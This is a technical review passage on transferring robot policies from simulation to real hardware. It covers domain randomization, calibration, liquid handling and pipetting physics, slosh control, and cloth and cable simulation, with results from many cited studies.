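Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested visual randomization. They trained a network to locate a simple geometric object on a table from one webcam image. Every training image came from a crude renderer, with random lights and camera positions, unrealistic textures and up to ten distracting objects. The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using its estimates, with conventional software planning the movement, picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts.

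The training variation had to include whatever would appear in reality. A network trained without distracting objects was off by 7.2 cm when real ones were present, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. The full method was accurate enough to grasp blocks several centimetres wide, but lowering a tube into a rack with a millimetre of clearance requires much more accuracy.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, taught an arm to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. They did little calibration and instead randomized 95 parameters over wide ranges, such as 0.1 to 5 for the puck's friction coefficient. A policy with memory trained this way succeeded in 89% of 28 real attempts, close to its 91% in simulation. A policy with neither randomization nor memory failed all ten attempts, so comparing it with the first policy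 overstates the effect of randomization. A policy with randomization but no memory succeeded in 67% of 12 attempts.

Peng and colleagues then retrained the policy several times, each time leaving one source of variation out:

| Left out of training | Real success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 28 |
| Variation in robot link masses | 64% | 22 |
| Variation in puck friction | 48% | 27 |
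| Variation in the time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| Sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

Timing and sensor noise mattered more here than mass or friction, so an engineer who attributed the reality gap mainly to physics would have randomized the less important parameters.

Andrychowicz and colleagues combined calibration and randomization on the Shadow Hand, which had to rotate a block in its palm to a series of target orientations. They centred many of the randomization ranges on the fitted values and kept them fairly narrow. Friction, for example, varied from 0.7 to 1.3 times its default. They also added effects the simulator lacked, including delays, slack in the tendons, brief losses of tracking and small random pushes on the block. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successful rotations.

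The policy achieved a median of 50 rotations in simulation and 13 on the real hand, where ten trials ranged from 1 to 50. The median on the real hand fell to 2 when either the varied physics or the added effects were removed, and to 0 with no randomization at all. With randomization, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach a level that it reached in about three years without it. Memory again helped, since policies without it achieved a median of 3.5 rotations at best. After the policy had handled a block in simulation for five seconds, the contents of its memory were enough to predict in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

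A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used the same type of hand to solve the puzzle. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of turns, and the policy only carried it out. The new method, automatic domain randomization, widens the ranges of the simulator's parameters as the policy improves. The hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble required 15 face rotations and in 20% when it required 26. This was a landmark in robot learning, but a laboratory could not use a machine that drops its sample in most long trials.

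### What newer systems achieve

By 2026, policies trained in simulation could do some tabletop tasks almost without fail. In tests by Ranawaka and colleagues, a pair of arms put a pot on a stove with 99% success, using a policy trained from scratch on simulated data. Another robot stacked dishes with 100% success, using a vision-language-action model, a network built on a vision-language model and trained on robot data to output movements. This model had already been trained on data from real robots doing other tasks, but its training data for stacking dishes came entirely from simulation.

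Ranawaka and colleagues also randomize shape and layout. From each reconstructed scene, their software generates "digital cousins", variants with different objects, arrangements or tasks. Training on varied objects raised real-world success with unfamiliar pots by 50 percentage points. Varied layouts helped less, raising success at storing a marker pen in new arrangements from 0 to 16%. Training one policy on simulated data for 13 tasks raised its average real-world success on them from 28% to 46%. Its success on seven tasks outside the training set stayed at 26%.

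Contact-rich assembly has also moved from simulation to real machines. NVIDIA's *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Industrial Robotic Assembly Applications* describes an industrial arm that places three gears on their shafts after training with no real-world data. The developers randomized joint friction, damping, controller strength and sensor noise. They also used a soft, force-based controller to carry out the policy's commands, so that a small misalignment would not cause a large force. The post shows that the transfer is possible, but it doesn't report a success rate, so readers can't judge how dependable it is.

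### Ranges that are too wide

Randomizing every simulator parameter heavily can make a policy too conservative to succeed on the real robot, because training requires it to work across all the simulated variations.

A robot might have to lift a soft 20 g container that dents if a finger presses harder than 0.6 N. If the training simulators have friction coefficients between 0.2 and 0.5, a squeeze of 0.5 N holds the container in all of them. If the range is widened to 0.1–0.5, even the firmest safe squeeze fails when the coefficient is below 0.16, which happens in about 16% of the simulators. If a lift earns 1 point and a drop loses 10, attempting the lift has an expected value of 0.84 − 1.6, or about −0.75. A policy without slip sensing therefore scores best by leaving the container on the bench, even though the lift would work every time if the real coefficient were 0.3.

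A similar compromise appeared in the ASID experiments. In simulation, the domain-randomized policy had one attempt to pick up a rod with an unknown weight distribution, and it always grasped it at the centre. That choice is reasonable on average but poor for most individual rods. Memory, touch or an exploratory movement can prevent this by letting the policy infer the system's physical properties before it commits to an action.

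Wide ranges also make learning harder. Da and colleagues warn that heavy randomization can destabilize training until the policy stops improving. A common remedy is to start with narrow ranges and widen them gradually, as Akkaya and colleagues did.

### Effects that no range covers

Randomization varies the parameters that a simulator has. If the simulator leaves an effect out, no setting reproduces it, and wider ranges don't help.

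In OpenAI's first model of the Shadow Hand, for example, the two outer joints of each finger bent by roughly equal amounts. In the real hand, the joint nearer the palm bends first, and how far each joint moves depends on its current position. Adjusting stiffness and damping could not correct the mismatch. Akkaya and colleagues added a simulated tendon running over pulleys, as in the real finger, and fitted the parameters again, which made the policy perform much better. The simulated hand in the block experiments also lacked a screw hole that sometimes caught the edge of an object on the real hand. In the same experiments, the policy could turn a ball only a few times in a row, perhaps because the team had not varied how objects roll.

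Small random forces can stand in for some effects missing from the simulator, and they make a policy robust to brief disturbances. They don't reproduce a systematic effect such as the pull of a stiff tube, because random pushes average out over time while the tube pulls the gripper in the same direction until the robot lets go.

Another remedy is to learn the missing part from data. A residual model is a neural network that corrects the simulator's prediction f:

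s_next = f(s, a; θ) + r(s, a)

where r is the learned correction. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend this when the simulator rests on a false assumption, and cite versions for uncertain contact, flexible joints and a soft pneumatic arm. The correction is only reliable near the motions in its training data. A model that has learned from slow transfers may be wrong about fast ones.

Engineers can also design a policy so that it doesn't depend on an effect that is hard to simulate. The Shadow Hand has pressure sensors in its fingertips, but Andrychowicz and colleagues withheld the sensor readings from the policy because they also vary with air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact, which the team could not model well. A policy that doesn't use a sensor is unaffected by errors in simulating it, but it also loses the information the sensor would provide.

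### Randomizing over what the data leave uncertain

Bayesian calibration joins identification and randomization. It starts with a prior distribution p(θ) over plausible parameters and updates it with recordings D from the real robot:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

The policy then trains across simulators drawn from this posterior distribution:

π* = argmax_π E_{θ ~ p(θ | D)} [ J(π, θ) ]

With no data, this is ordinary domain randomization. With data that settle every parameter, it becomes system identification.

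In the pushing example, suppose the mass lies between 20 and 50 g and the friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.5. After one push at constant speed, the posterior is a thin curve of pairs whose product is 10 g. Every pair on the curve requires the same pushing force, so a policy for pushing no longer has to allow for different forces. The push helps very little with grasping, because the squeeze needed still ranges from 0.20 to 1.23 N. Training on the posterior keeps a grasping policy cautious until someone weighs the tube, whereas a single least-squares estimate would hide that range.

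The obstacle is p(D | θ), because a simulator can generate trajectories but usually provides no formula for the probability of a given recording. BayesSim (Ramos et al., 2019) works without this formula by drawing many parameter values from the prior, simulating each one, and training a network to predict a distribution over parameters from the resulting motion. Given a recording from the real robot, the network returns an approximate posterior.

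SimOpt (Chebotar et al., 2019) trains a policy across the current distribution of simulator parameters and runs it a few times on the real robot. It then shifts the distribution so that simulated runs look more like the real ones, and repeats the cycle. The method is not strictly Bayesian. Because the real runs are of the task itself, they tend to reveal the parameters that matter for it.

ASID also fits a distribution, but there is less reason to read it as a measure of uncertainty. ASID minimizes the average squared error over the distribution, and that error is lowest when all the probability is on the best-fitting value. The remaining spread therefore depends partly on when the search stopped.

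All these methods assume that some setting of the simulator matches reality. If none does, more data narrow the posterior around a value that may be wrong. With enough of the cube tosses that Acosta and colleagues recorded, a Bayesian method could become nearly certain of one friction coefficient in Drake and a different one in Bullet, neither of which matches the measured value. Engineers therefore often keep the ranges somewhat wider than the posterior suggests.

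### Training on simulated and real data together

Real recordings can also train the policy directly. In co-training, the policy learns from a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task done correctly. It minimizes

L = α L_real + (1 − α) L_sim

where each L measures how far the policy's actions differ from the demonstrated ones, and α sets the weight of the real data. The weight matters because simulated examples are so much more numerous. With 50 real demonstrations and 5,000 simulated ones of equal length, unweighted sampling would draw real data only about 1% of the time. Setting α to 0.3 would raise that to 30%, at the price of repeating each real example often enough that the policy might memorize it.

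Simulation supplies many layouts and starting positions, while real demonstrations contain true camera images, delays and contact, including effects that nobody has modelled. In the tests by Ranawaka and colleagues, adding a small amount of real data raised the success rate for storing a marker from 60% to 92% and improved most of their other results. DexBioLab has tried mixing simulated and real data on laboratory tasks.

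Co-training loses the main advantage of pure simulation, since someone has to operate the robot to record demonstrations. It also uses real data less efficiently than identification, because a demonstration helps mainly with the task it shows, while one well-chosen push can determine a friction coefficient for every later task with that object. But demonstrations may be easier when the simulator has no parameter to fit for an effect.

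### Which laboratory unknowns are parameters

To distinguish a wrong parameter from missing physics, an engineer can repeat the same motion on the real robot several times, fit the simulator as well as possible, and compare the remaining error with the scatter between repeats. If the error is no larger than the scatter, the parameters are good enough for that motion. If it is larger and always in the same direction, the simulator is probably missing a physical effect. The test should include motions not used in the fit, because flexible parameters can compensate for a missing effect in the motions they were fitted to.

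For a typical rigid-body simulator, common laboratory unknowns divide as follows:

| Unknown | Status | What an engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of a closed tube | Parameter | Weigh it, or vary it over the possible fill levels |
| Friction between gripper and tube | Parameter | Measure it dry and wet, and vary it between the two |
| Positions of racks and cameras | Parameter | Calibrate, then vary by the remaining error |
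| Motor delay and gear slack | Parameter, once the model includes them | Time the response to sudden commands |
| Torque that loosens a cap | Parameter, if the cap turns on a simulated joint | Measure several caps and vary the torque |
| A cap that jams on a crossed thread | Missing if the cap turns on a simulated joint | Simulate the thread itself, or use real data |
| Liquid moving in an open tube | Missing | Add a fluid model, or use real data |
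| The seal of a pipette tip | Missing | Test on the real pipette |
| Tubing that bends, film that peels | Missing | Add a model of soft materials, or use real data |

The division depends on the simulator as well as the laboratory. A rigid-body engine has no parameter for viscosity, but a simulator that includes liquids does, and engineers can fit or vary it. The division can also depend on how fast the robot moves. In a closed, half-full tube, the liquid shifts whenever the robot tilts the tube. For slow handling, a rigid tube with a randomized centre of mass may be close enough. If the robot shakes the tube to mix the contents, the liquid moves separately from the tube and strikes its ends, which a fixed centre of mass cannot reproduce.

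## Pouring, pipetting and other handling of liquids

Six numbers describe a rigid tube's position and tilt, but the water inside has no fixed shape, so a simulator has to track how each part of it moves. Many popular robot-learning engines don't do this. *SCOOP'D* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study of scooping objects out of water, lists PyBullet, MuJoCo and Isaac Gym among those that don't support liquid handling. To simulate a robot arm pouring, a team often has to write its own link between a rigid-body engine and a separate liquid solver, according to *Alloy* (Gupta and Rohilla, 2026), which presents an engine that combines the two.

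Liquids also take much more computation to simulate. In *Learning Autonomous Surgical Irrigation and Suction with the da Vinci Research Kit*, Ou and Tavakoli (2024) report that one physics step took 24.1 ms for 250,000 liquid particles, compared with less than 3 ms for a scene with 20 robots.

### How simulators represent liquid

Smoothed-particle hydrodynamics (SPH) divides a liquid into particles of fixed mass. The density at particle i is a weighted sum over its neighbours:

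ρ_i = Σ_j m_j W(|x_i − x_j|)

where m_j is a neighbour's mass, x a position, and W a weight that falls to zero a short distance away. Where the density is too high, the solver applies a pressure that pushes particles apart. The total mass stays constant because no particle gains or loses any, and equal and opposite forces between particles conserve momentum. Volume is only approximately constant in the basic method, which lets the liquid compress a little.

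Position-based fluid solvers adjust particle positions directly instead of computing pressure forces. The solver moves each particle as gravity alone would, then shifts the particles in repeated rounds to reduce crowding and overlap with the container. Finally, it computes each particle's velocity from the distance it moved. The method is fast and stable, so it suits training by trial and error. But the solver usually stops after a fixed number of rounds, so the liquid's apparent stiffness and viscosity depend partly on that number and on the time step.

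The material point method (MPM) stores mass and velocity on particles but computes forces on a grid. At each step, the solver transfers mass and momentum from the particles to the grid, updates the grid velocities, and uses them to move the particles. The transfers conserve mass and momentum but blur details smaller than a grid cell. MPM can also simulate dough, sand or thick pastes, because the developer can choose the law that relates deformation to stress.

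The solver must also exchange forces with the robot. In Alloy, a light liquid can follow its container without pushing back, while a heavier one exerts a force on the container and gripper. Gupta and Rohilla checked the force of still water on a wall and found an error of 1.1%, which is little evidence of accuracy for moving water. In their simulated pouring task, a trained policy succeeded in 118 of 128 attempts, but an attempt needed to get only 75% of the water into the bowl to count as a success. Other simulated tasks define success differently, and *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) lists one that checks only how far the vessel tilts.

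Resolution limits what any of these methods can represent. An example scene in *Alloy* uses 1,536 particles for a 98 mL block of water, so each particle stands for 64 µL, more than six times the volume of a 10 µL drop.

### Gravity in the beaker, surface tension in the tip

The Bond number compares the effects of gravity and surface tension on a liquid:

Bo = ρ g L² / γ

where ρ is the liquid's density, g the acceleration due to gravity, L the width of the opening and γ the surface tension. For water, ρ is 1,000 kg/m³ and γ is about 0.072 N/m. At the mouth of a beaker 50 mm wide,

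Bo = 1,000 × 9.81 × 0.05² / 0.072 ≈ 340

The Bond number (Bo), the ratio of gravitational to surface tension forces, scales with the square of the opening's width. At a 0.5 mm pipette tip it is about 0.03, which is 10,000 times lower than at a pouring opening 100 times wider. The two forces balance at a width of about 2.7 mm. Because surface tension rather than gravity dominates at the pipette tip, success at pouring does not carry over to dispensing microlitres.

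Surface tension can hold a drop on a pipette tip if the drop weighs less than about πdγ, where d is the tip's diameter and γ is the liquid's surface tension. For water on a 0.5 mm tip, this limit is 0.00011 N, the weight of 11.5 µL. A 10 µL dose may therefore stay on the tip until the tip touches the wall of the well. In a simulator without surface tension, the drop would fall at once.

How far a liquid rises in a tip also depends on the tip's material. Water would climb about 59 mm up a clean glass tube with a 0.5 mm bore but would not climb a polypropylene tube of the same size, because it wets glass well and polypropylene poorly. To reproduce this difference, a simulator needs a contact angle, the angle at which the liquid's surface meets the wall. It also needs much finer particles. With ten particles across the tip, a 10 µL drop would take 80,000 particles, which a graphics card can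 handle. The 98 mL block would take nearly 800 million at the same resolution, so simulating a tip together with the reservoir it draws from is much harder than simulating the tip alone.

Surface tension also affects the end of a pour. Once the stream thins to a few millimetres, it breaks into drips, and water that wets the glass can run back under the lip and down the outside of the beaker.

The more viscous a liquid is, the more slowly it flows when poured or pipetted. Glycerol, which is about 1,400 times as viscous as water at room temperature, leaves a tilted cup slowly and coats the wall. It also enters a pipette slowly, so a robot that lifts the tip too soon takes up too little.

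Robot simulators usually compute only the liquid and treat the air as empty space, which leaves out several effects. Air entering a narrow-necked bottle as it empties can make the stream pulse. Foam raises the visible surface without adding much liquid, and many cell-culture media foam easily because they contain protein. In a pipette, a 2 µL bubble leaves a 10 µL dose 20% short.

### Pouring with a simulated plan

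Schober, Güldenring and colleagues (2024) automated pouring for cell culture in *Vision-based robot manipulation of transparent liquid containers in a laboratory setting*. Culture flasks have small necks, and turning only the robot's wrist would swing the pouring container's lip away from the opening, so the arm turns the container around the point where the liquid leaves it. The team simulated 6,805 such pours in NVIDIA Flex, a particle-based simulator. For each real pour, software picked the simulated pour that best matched the starting and target volumes with the least spillage, and the robot replayed its motion.

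In 50 real pours from a culture flask, the root-mean-square error was 10.8 mL and the largest error was 49.3 mL. For a media bottle, the root-mean-square error was 29.2 mL. Spills averaged less than 1 mL, so the motion transferred much better than the predicted flow. In the full system, a camera also had to estimate the starting volume, and the error for a 30 mL target rose to 21.4 mL. The robot still completed all ten attempts at changing the culture medium, so completing a workflow doesn't mean the volumes are accurate. Schober and colleagues conclude that the system is unsuitable for precise experiments.

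Measuring a liquid's properties first can make such plans more accurate. In *FORM*, Tretiakov, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a robot pour glycerol once while a camera tracked the level in the receiving cup. Software estimated the viscosity from how quickly the level rose, and used the final volume to calibrate how strongly the liquid clung to the wall. MPM simulations then found the tilt angle for each of six target volumes from 60 to 160 mL. The robot poured each target volume five times without feedback, and the average was always within 3.8 mL of the target, though individual pours may have missed by more.

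The fitted viscosity was 3.44 Pa·s, more than twice the usual value for pure glycerol at 20 °C. Like the friction coefficients fitted to cube tosses, it may partly compensate for other errors in the model. A model with this value could still predict pours from the same cup well but fail with a different spout. Thick liquids are easier to pour this way because they slosh less and leave more time to stop the pour.

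### Policies trained on simulated liquid

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Sound of Simulation*, trained a pouring policy without any real robot data. A simulator supplied images and arm movements for pours of a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of a container's contents, with variations in the liquid's density and viscosity, the lighting and the camera position. Sound is also useful because its pitch changes as a container fills, even when the container is opaque. The simulator could not produce realistic sound, so the team further trained a video-to-audio model on 1,031 clips of people pouring and used it to add sound to the simulated pours.

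The team tested the policy on a real arm with eight combinations of liquid and container, pouring 12 times with each. The error, calculated as the difference between the poured and requested amounts divided by the requested amount, averaged 0.40 with sound and 0.52 with vision alone. Sound reduced the error by 29% with opaque containers and by 16% with transparent ones. The policy transferred to new liquids and containers, but a typical error of 40 mL on a 100 mL request is far too large for most laboratory work.

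Scooping transferred better. In *SCOOP'D*, a robot learned from demonstrations in OmniGibson, a simulator that includes liquids, to lift floating objects with a ladle. Although the team did not tune the simulated water to match real water, the robot succeeded in 82.5% of 240 real attempts with easier objects such as table-tennis balls and mushrooms. With harder items, including bottle caps that could sink and cream that spread, it succeeded in 48% of 100 attempts.

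The policy works despite inaccurately simulated water because a camera tracks the object throughout and the ladle follows it as it drifts. The robot scooped a small cube in 17 of 20 attempts when the policy received the object's position relative to the ladle, but in only seven when it received the two positions separately. Errors in the simulated water also matter less because the task doesn't require any particular amount of water in the ladle.

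Ou and Tavakoli trained policies in a position-based fluid simulation to rinse and drain a surgical site, using camera images as feedback. On a real surgical robot, the suction policy left an average of 2.64 g of liquid in trials that started with more than 20 g, and 2.24 g in trials that started with more than 30 g. That might be good enough for clearing a view, but in a laboratory wash the same residue could carry over unwanted reagent and dilute the next solution.

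### Carrying liquid without spilling

For carrying an open container, a much simpler model than a particle solver can be enough. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, represent the liquid as a pendulum whose rod stays perpendicular to the surface. Its length comes from the liquid's natural sloshing frequency. For a cylinder of radius R filled to height h, the standard result is

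l = R / (ξ tanh(ξh/R)),  with ξ ≈ 1.84

In an 80 mm wide container filled to 100 mm, the pendulum that models the sloshing liquid is about 22 mm long and swings 3.4 times a second. During an emergency stop, the controller recalculates the braking motion 20 times a second to keep the predicted slosh below 5°.

On a real Franka arm carrying water, a controller that accounted for the liquid kept the largest slosh angles to 5.0 to 6.2°, compared with 8.3 to 26.4° for one that smoothed its braking but ignored the liquid. At the wall of this container, a 5° slosh raises the water by 3.5 mm and a 26.4° slosh by 20 mm. Accounting for the liquid increased the stopping time from about 0.7 to 1.0 second in one of the two test situations and made little difference in the other.

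The controller calculated the pendulum's swing from the robot's motion, assuming that the liquid's surface started level with the container, and did not measure the liquid during the stop. When the team deliberately made the pendulum 50% too long, the slosh rose to 7.7°, which may be acceptable in a half-full beaker but not in one filled to the brim. A test tube 15 mm wide corresponds to a pendulum about 4 mm long, and in simulation, pendulums of 10 mm or less needed an extra penalty on fast swinging.

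Even a full fluid solver can be inaccurate. In *Knowing What You Carry*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated vehicles with partly filled tanks, using a method that combines particles with a grid. Their solver overpredicted the roll of a freely rolling tank by 37% compared with experiments. They also caution that simple slosh models become less accurate near resonance, when the carrier moves at about the liquid's natural frequency.

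### Feedback that makes up for a poor fluid model

If a fluid model predicts that a tilted beaker delivers 10 g of water per second but the real flow is 7 g per second, a robot that pours for ten seconds to deliver 100 g delivers only 70 g. With a scale under the receiver, the robot can start tilting the beaker back when the measured mass plus the predicted outflow during the return reaches 100 g. If the model predicts 5 g of further outflow and the real amount is 3.5 g, the pour ends at 98.5 g. The 30% modelling error now leaves the pour 1.5 g short instead of 30 g, because the robot uses the model only to predict the end of the pour.

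A robot without a scale under the receiver has to infer the poured mass. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that images of a steady pour hardly change as the mass accumulates, so a single image may not show when to stop. *FlowVLA*, their system, estimates the flow from camera images, joint positions and forces at the wrist, then sums it over time to get the poured mass. It also predicts how much water will leave while the robot tilts the container back upright. The team trained it on real demonstrations with a scale under the receiver, but the robot poured without scale readings.

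The table shows the average error when the robot poured 100, 200 or 300 g of water from a coffee pot. It includes only completed pours.

| How the robot decided when to stop | Average error |
|---|---|
| Drop in wrist load, uncalibrated | 95.6 g |
| Policy using images and joint positions | 66.6 g |
| Policy that also received wrist forces (ForceVLA) | 50.3 g |
| Drop in wrist load, calibrated against a scale | 19.9 g |
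| Estimated total mass, without predicted outflow | 19.1 g |
| Estimated total mass plus predicted outflow | 13.1 g |

The two wrist-load methods replayed recorded arm motions with the containers in their original places, an easier task. Even so, the uncalibrated load was unreliable, because the arm's motion, the container's tilt and sloshing all change the force on the wrist. Giving a policy force readings helped, but keeping an explicit running total helped much more.

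The full system completed the task and came within 10% of the target in 53.7% of all attempts. Many of the other attempts failed when the robot tried to grasp the pot. Versions trained separately for other liquids and containers had an average error of 11.9 g for 100 g of cooking oil, 9.1 g for 100 g of saturated brine, and 34.5 g for 200 g of water from a wide-mouthed kettle. The kettle error was probably larger because a fast flow lets more extra liquid out during any delay in stopping.

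Each kind of feedback has its own weakness. A scale works with opaque containers and foaming liquids, but it gives a false reading if the robot presses on the receiver. The sound of pouring depends on the container's shape and can be hard to hear near a fume hood. A camera is useful only when it can detect the liquid level, which is difficult in clear glassware. With any of these sensors, the robot still needs to slow down near the target amount, because a sensor can't reverse an overpour.

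### Letting the pipette measure the volume

Commercial pipetting hardware avoids most of these problems by measuring the volume mechanically. In a common type of pipette, a piston moves a set distance and displaces a set volume of air, which draws in nearly the same volume of liquid. The robot only has to place the tip correctly and move the plunger between its stops, so it doesn't need to predict the flow.

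Ayeche, Sid and colleagues (2026) built an autonomous liquid handler for $1,400 in *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling with Browser-Based Remote Supervision and Closed-Loop Experimental Design*. They mounted an ordinary Eppendorf pipette on a converted 3D printer and used small motors to press its buttons. From 200 to 1,000 µL, the average delivered volume was within 2% of the setting, and repeat doses varied by 1.1 to 4.5%. *PANDA-film* (2026) reports that an automated pipette set to 10 µL delivered 9.7 ± 0.8 µL, an average only 3% low but with a scatter of 8% of the dose.

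Robot arms can use the same approach. *Robotic System for Chemical Experiment Automation with Dual Demonstration* (2025) describes a pipette holder that a mobile robot can grip, with one motor to press the plunger and another to eject the tip. Schober and colleagues needed a few millilitres of trypsin, an enzyme that detaches cells, for their protocol, and fitted a mechanical dispenser to the bottle rather than pouring from it.

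Some liquid-handling problems remain even with mechanical metering. Air can enter if the tip is too shallow, a drop can stay on the outside of the tip, and a viscous liquid may need a slower stroke. But engineers can usually measure these effects for each liquid and adjust the speed, depth and waiting time without simulating the flow.

The reality gap matters most for open pouring and for pipettes that a robot operates with its fingers. On a 1,000 µL pipette with a 15 mm plunger stroke, for example, a robot that started drawing liquid with the plunger 0.5 mm short of the first stop, which sets the volume, would draw about 33 µL too little. The robot would also have to feel the difference between that stop and the second, which blows out the last of the liquid.

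## Tubing, films, bags and gloves

Tubing, films, bags and gloves are deformable. They can take a very large number of shapes, so a simulator has to follow many points at once, as it does with liquids. *FabricBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for two-armed robots that handle fabric, represents a T-shirt by 9,371 points. Describing one shape of the shirt therefore takes 28,113 numbers, compared with six for a rigid tube. Soft materials also resist stretching and bending, so the simulator has to compute forces inside the object as well as at its surface.

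Lines, such as tubing and cables, bend and twist along their length. Sheets, such as sealing film and wipes, can fold over and hide part of their surface from the camera. Shells, such as bags and gloves, are sheets that enclose a space, and a robot usually has to open them before use. Soft solids, such as gels and rubber stoppers, deform throughout their volume.

### Springs, constraints and finite elements

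A mass-spring model treats the material as small masses joined by springs. Each spring pulls with force

f = k (ℓ − ℓ₀)

where k is its stiffness, ℓ its current length and ℓ₀ its rest length. The right value of k depends on how finely the developer divides the material. Suppose a strip of film resists stretching with 100 N/m. A single spring needs k = 100 N/m to reproduce this, but ten springs in a row each need 1,000 N/m. A developer who divides the strip more finely and keeps the old value makes it ten times as stretchy.

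Position-based dynamics works much as it does for liquids, except that each round of shifts brings neighbouring points closer to the right distance apart. If each round removes half of the remaining stretch, two rounds leave 25% of it and ten rounds leave 0.1%. The same setting can therefore produce rubbery film in a program that runs few rounds and almost rigid film in one that runs many, although newer versions of the method depend less on the number of rounds.

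A finite-element model divides a sheet into small triangles and uses a law for the material to compute the energy stored in each one. For simple stretching, the energy is

W = ½ K ε² A

where K is the stiffness of the sheet, ε the fraction by which it has stretched and A the area of the triangle. If the developer splits a triangle in two, each piece has half the area and the total energy stays the same. K is therefore a property of the material, and a textile laboratory can measure it.

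Contact settings may still make sense in only one solver. Many cloth solvers look for contact only at the mesh points, so the cloth's "thickness" has to exceed the spacing between points, or a finger can slip through. Friction is a subtler case. *FabricBench* explains that solvers with smoothed friction let cloth creep out of a gripper at speed

v = v₀ (1 − √(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the friction limit in use and v₀ is a smoothing speed set by the developer. At half the limit, the cloth creeps at 0.29 v₀. Developers can compensate by raising the friction coefficient μ, but this causes trouble when the gripper opens. Fabric wrapped around a fingertip through an angle θ can resist a pull e^(μθ) times as large as the tension at its other end. For half a turn, this factor is 2.6 at μ = 0.3 and 111 at μ = 1.5. The higher value keeps the cloth in the gripper but can also stop it from coming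 off.

### How far simulated garments are from real ones

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)*, used a depth camera to record robot arms lifting, flinging and folding real garments. They measured the fabrics' stretch, bending, thickness and weight on textile-testing machines. They tuned friction and damping on one garment and used the same values for all the others. The table shows the average distance from a recorded point to the nearest point on the simulated garment, averaged over seven garments. Its values are based on the assumption that the published distances are in metres.

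| Motion | PyBullet | Isaac Sim | GarmentDynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 2.7 cm | 3.3 cm | 2.0 cm |
| Lift | 3.9 cm | 4.0 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Fling | 6.4 cm | 6.1 cm | 4.1 cm |

GarmentDynamics is the team's own finite-element simulator. All three simulators are least accurate for fast motion, partly because air drag and inertia matter more. A 2 cm error may be acceptable when folding a shirt, but it would make a gripper miss the end of a tube. These figures also leave out the difficulty of gripping, because the software moved the held points of the cloth directly. When the team simulated the grippers too, errors grew, and PyBullet's grippers passed through the garments.

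*FabricBench* tested the grip by replaying a real robot's motion for picking up, holding and releasing a T-shirt 45 times in each of four simulators.

| Simulator | Grasped | Held | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Sim | 3 | 0 | – |
| Newton, VBD solver | 39 | 39 | 0 |
| Newton, Style3D solver | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Newton, Style3D solver with the team's contact model | 45 | 45 | 45 |

In both unmodified Newton solvers, the fingers sank into the fabric and stayed there after the gripper opened. The team designed the contact model that performed best and ran the others mostly at their released settings, so tuning those others better might narrow the difference.

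The new model also transmits forces in both directions between cloth and rigid objects. When the team switched this off, the simulated robot lifted the bag while the snack bar inside it stayed on the table in all 20 runs. A success check that did not test whether the snack bar rose with the bag would have counted 18 of those runs as successes.

### Routing cables with a simulation running

Some policies transfer even though their simulated material is crude. In *SILO*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to thread a cable through U-shaped clips. They modelled the cable as a chain of rigid capsules with springs at the joints. The springs' rest angles drift towards the current bend, so the cable keeps some of its curve. The settings don't correspond to standard material properties, but the model is fast enough to run thousands of copies at once. The arm uses planning software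 to grasp the cable and carry it to each clip, and the learned policy only has to thread it through.

In SILO ("simulation in the loop"), a simulator runs while the real robot works. The simulator applies each of the policy's commands to a simulated copy of the arm and computes the resulting joint angles, and the real arm moves to those angles. The software then updates the simulated arm to match the real one. This reduces the effect of differences between simulated and real motors and keeps the arm from hitting the clips. It does not correct errors in the simulated cable physics, because the running simulation contains no cable. Cameras supply the real cable's position.

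SILO succeeded in 24 of 24 attempts with one clip, 22 of 24 with two and 18 of 24 with three. An earlier system trained on thousands of demonstrations managed 19, 14 and 12, but the comparison is rough because SILO receives the exact position of every clip. With three clips, SILO also succeeded in 18 of 24 attempts with an Ethernet cable and 14 of 24 with a thicker HDMI cable.

Tao and colleagues then tested one clip from 20 starting positions, including sharp cable angles. SILO succeeded from 15. A policy that ran without the simulation, trained with a carefully matched motor controller and a penalty for collisions, succeeded from ten, but chance could explain the difference. Varying the cable's starting position in training had a clearer effect. Policies succeeded from 15 positions when the start varied by 40 cm, but from only five when the cable always started in line with the clip.

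### From camera images to garments and bags

In *SimWeaver*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language-action model π0.5 on 200 simulated demonstrations of each task and no real ones. To generate the demonstrations, their software chose grasp points from labelled landmarks, such as the tips of a bag's handles, checked that the points were exposed, and tried again if a grasp failed. Each simulated object's physical properties came from a library of measured fabrics.

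Three cameras of the same model, with identical settings, produced colours that differed by up to 39 units on a scale of 0 to 255. The team varied the colour and brightness of the training images to cover such differences. Without this step, the policies failed every real attempt at all five tasks, so good cloth physics alone would not have been enough.

*FabricBench* later trained the same model for similar tasks, again on 200 simulated demonstrations each. The table compares success rates from the two projects.

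| Task | *SimWeaver*, real | *FabricBench*, simulated | *FabricBench*, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a snack in a bag and lift it | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 91% | 36% | 35% |
| Flatten a T-shirt | 83% | 82% | 55% |
| Flatten silk | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| Grasp and lift silk | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| Carry a bag by its handles | – | 66% | 50% |

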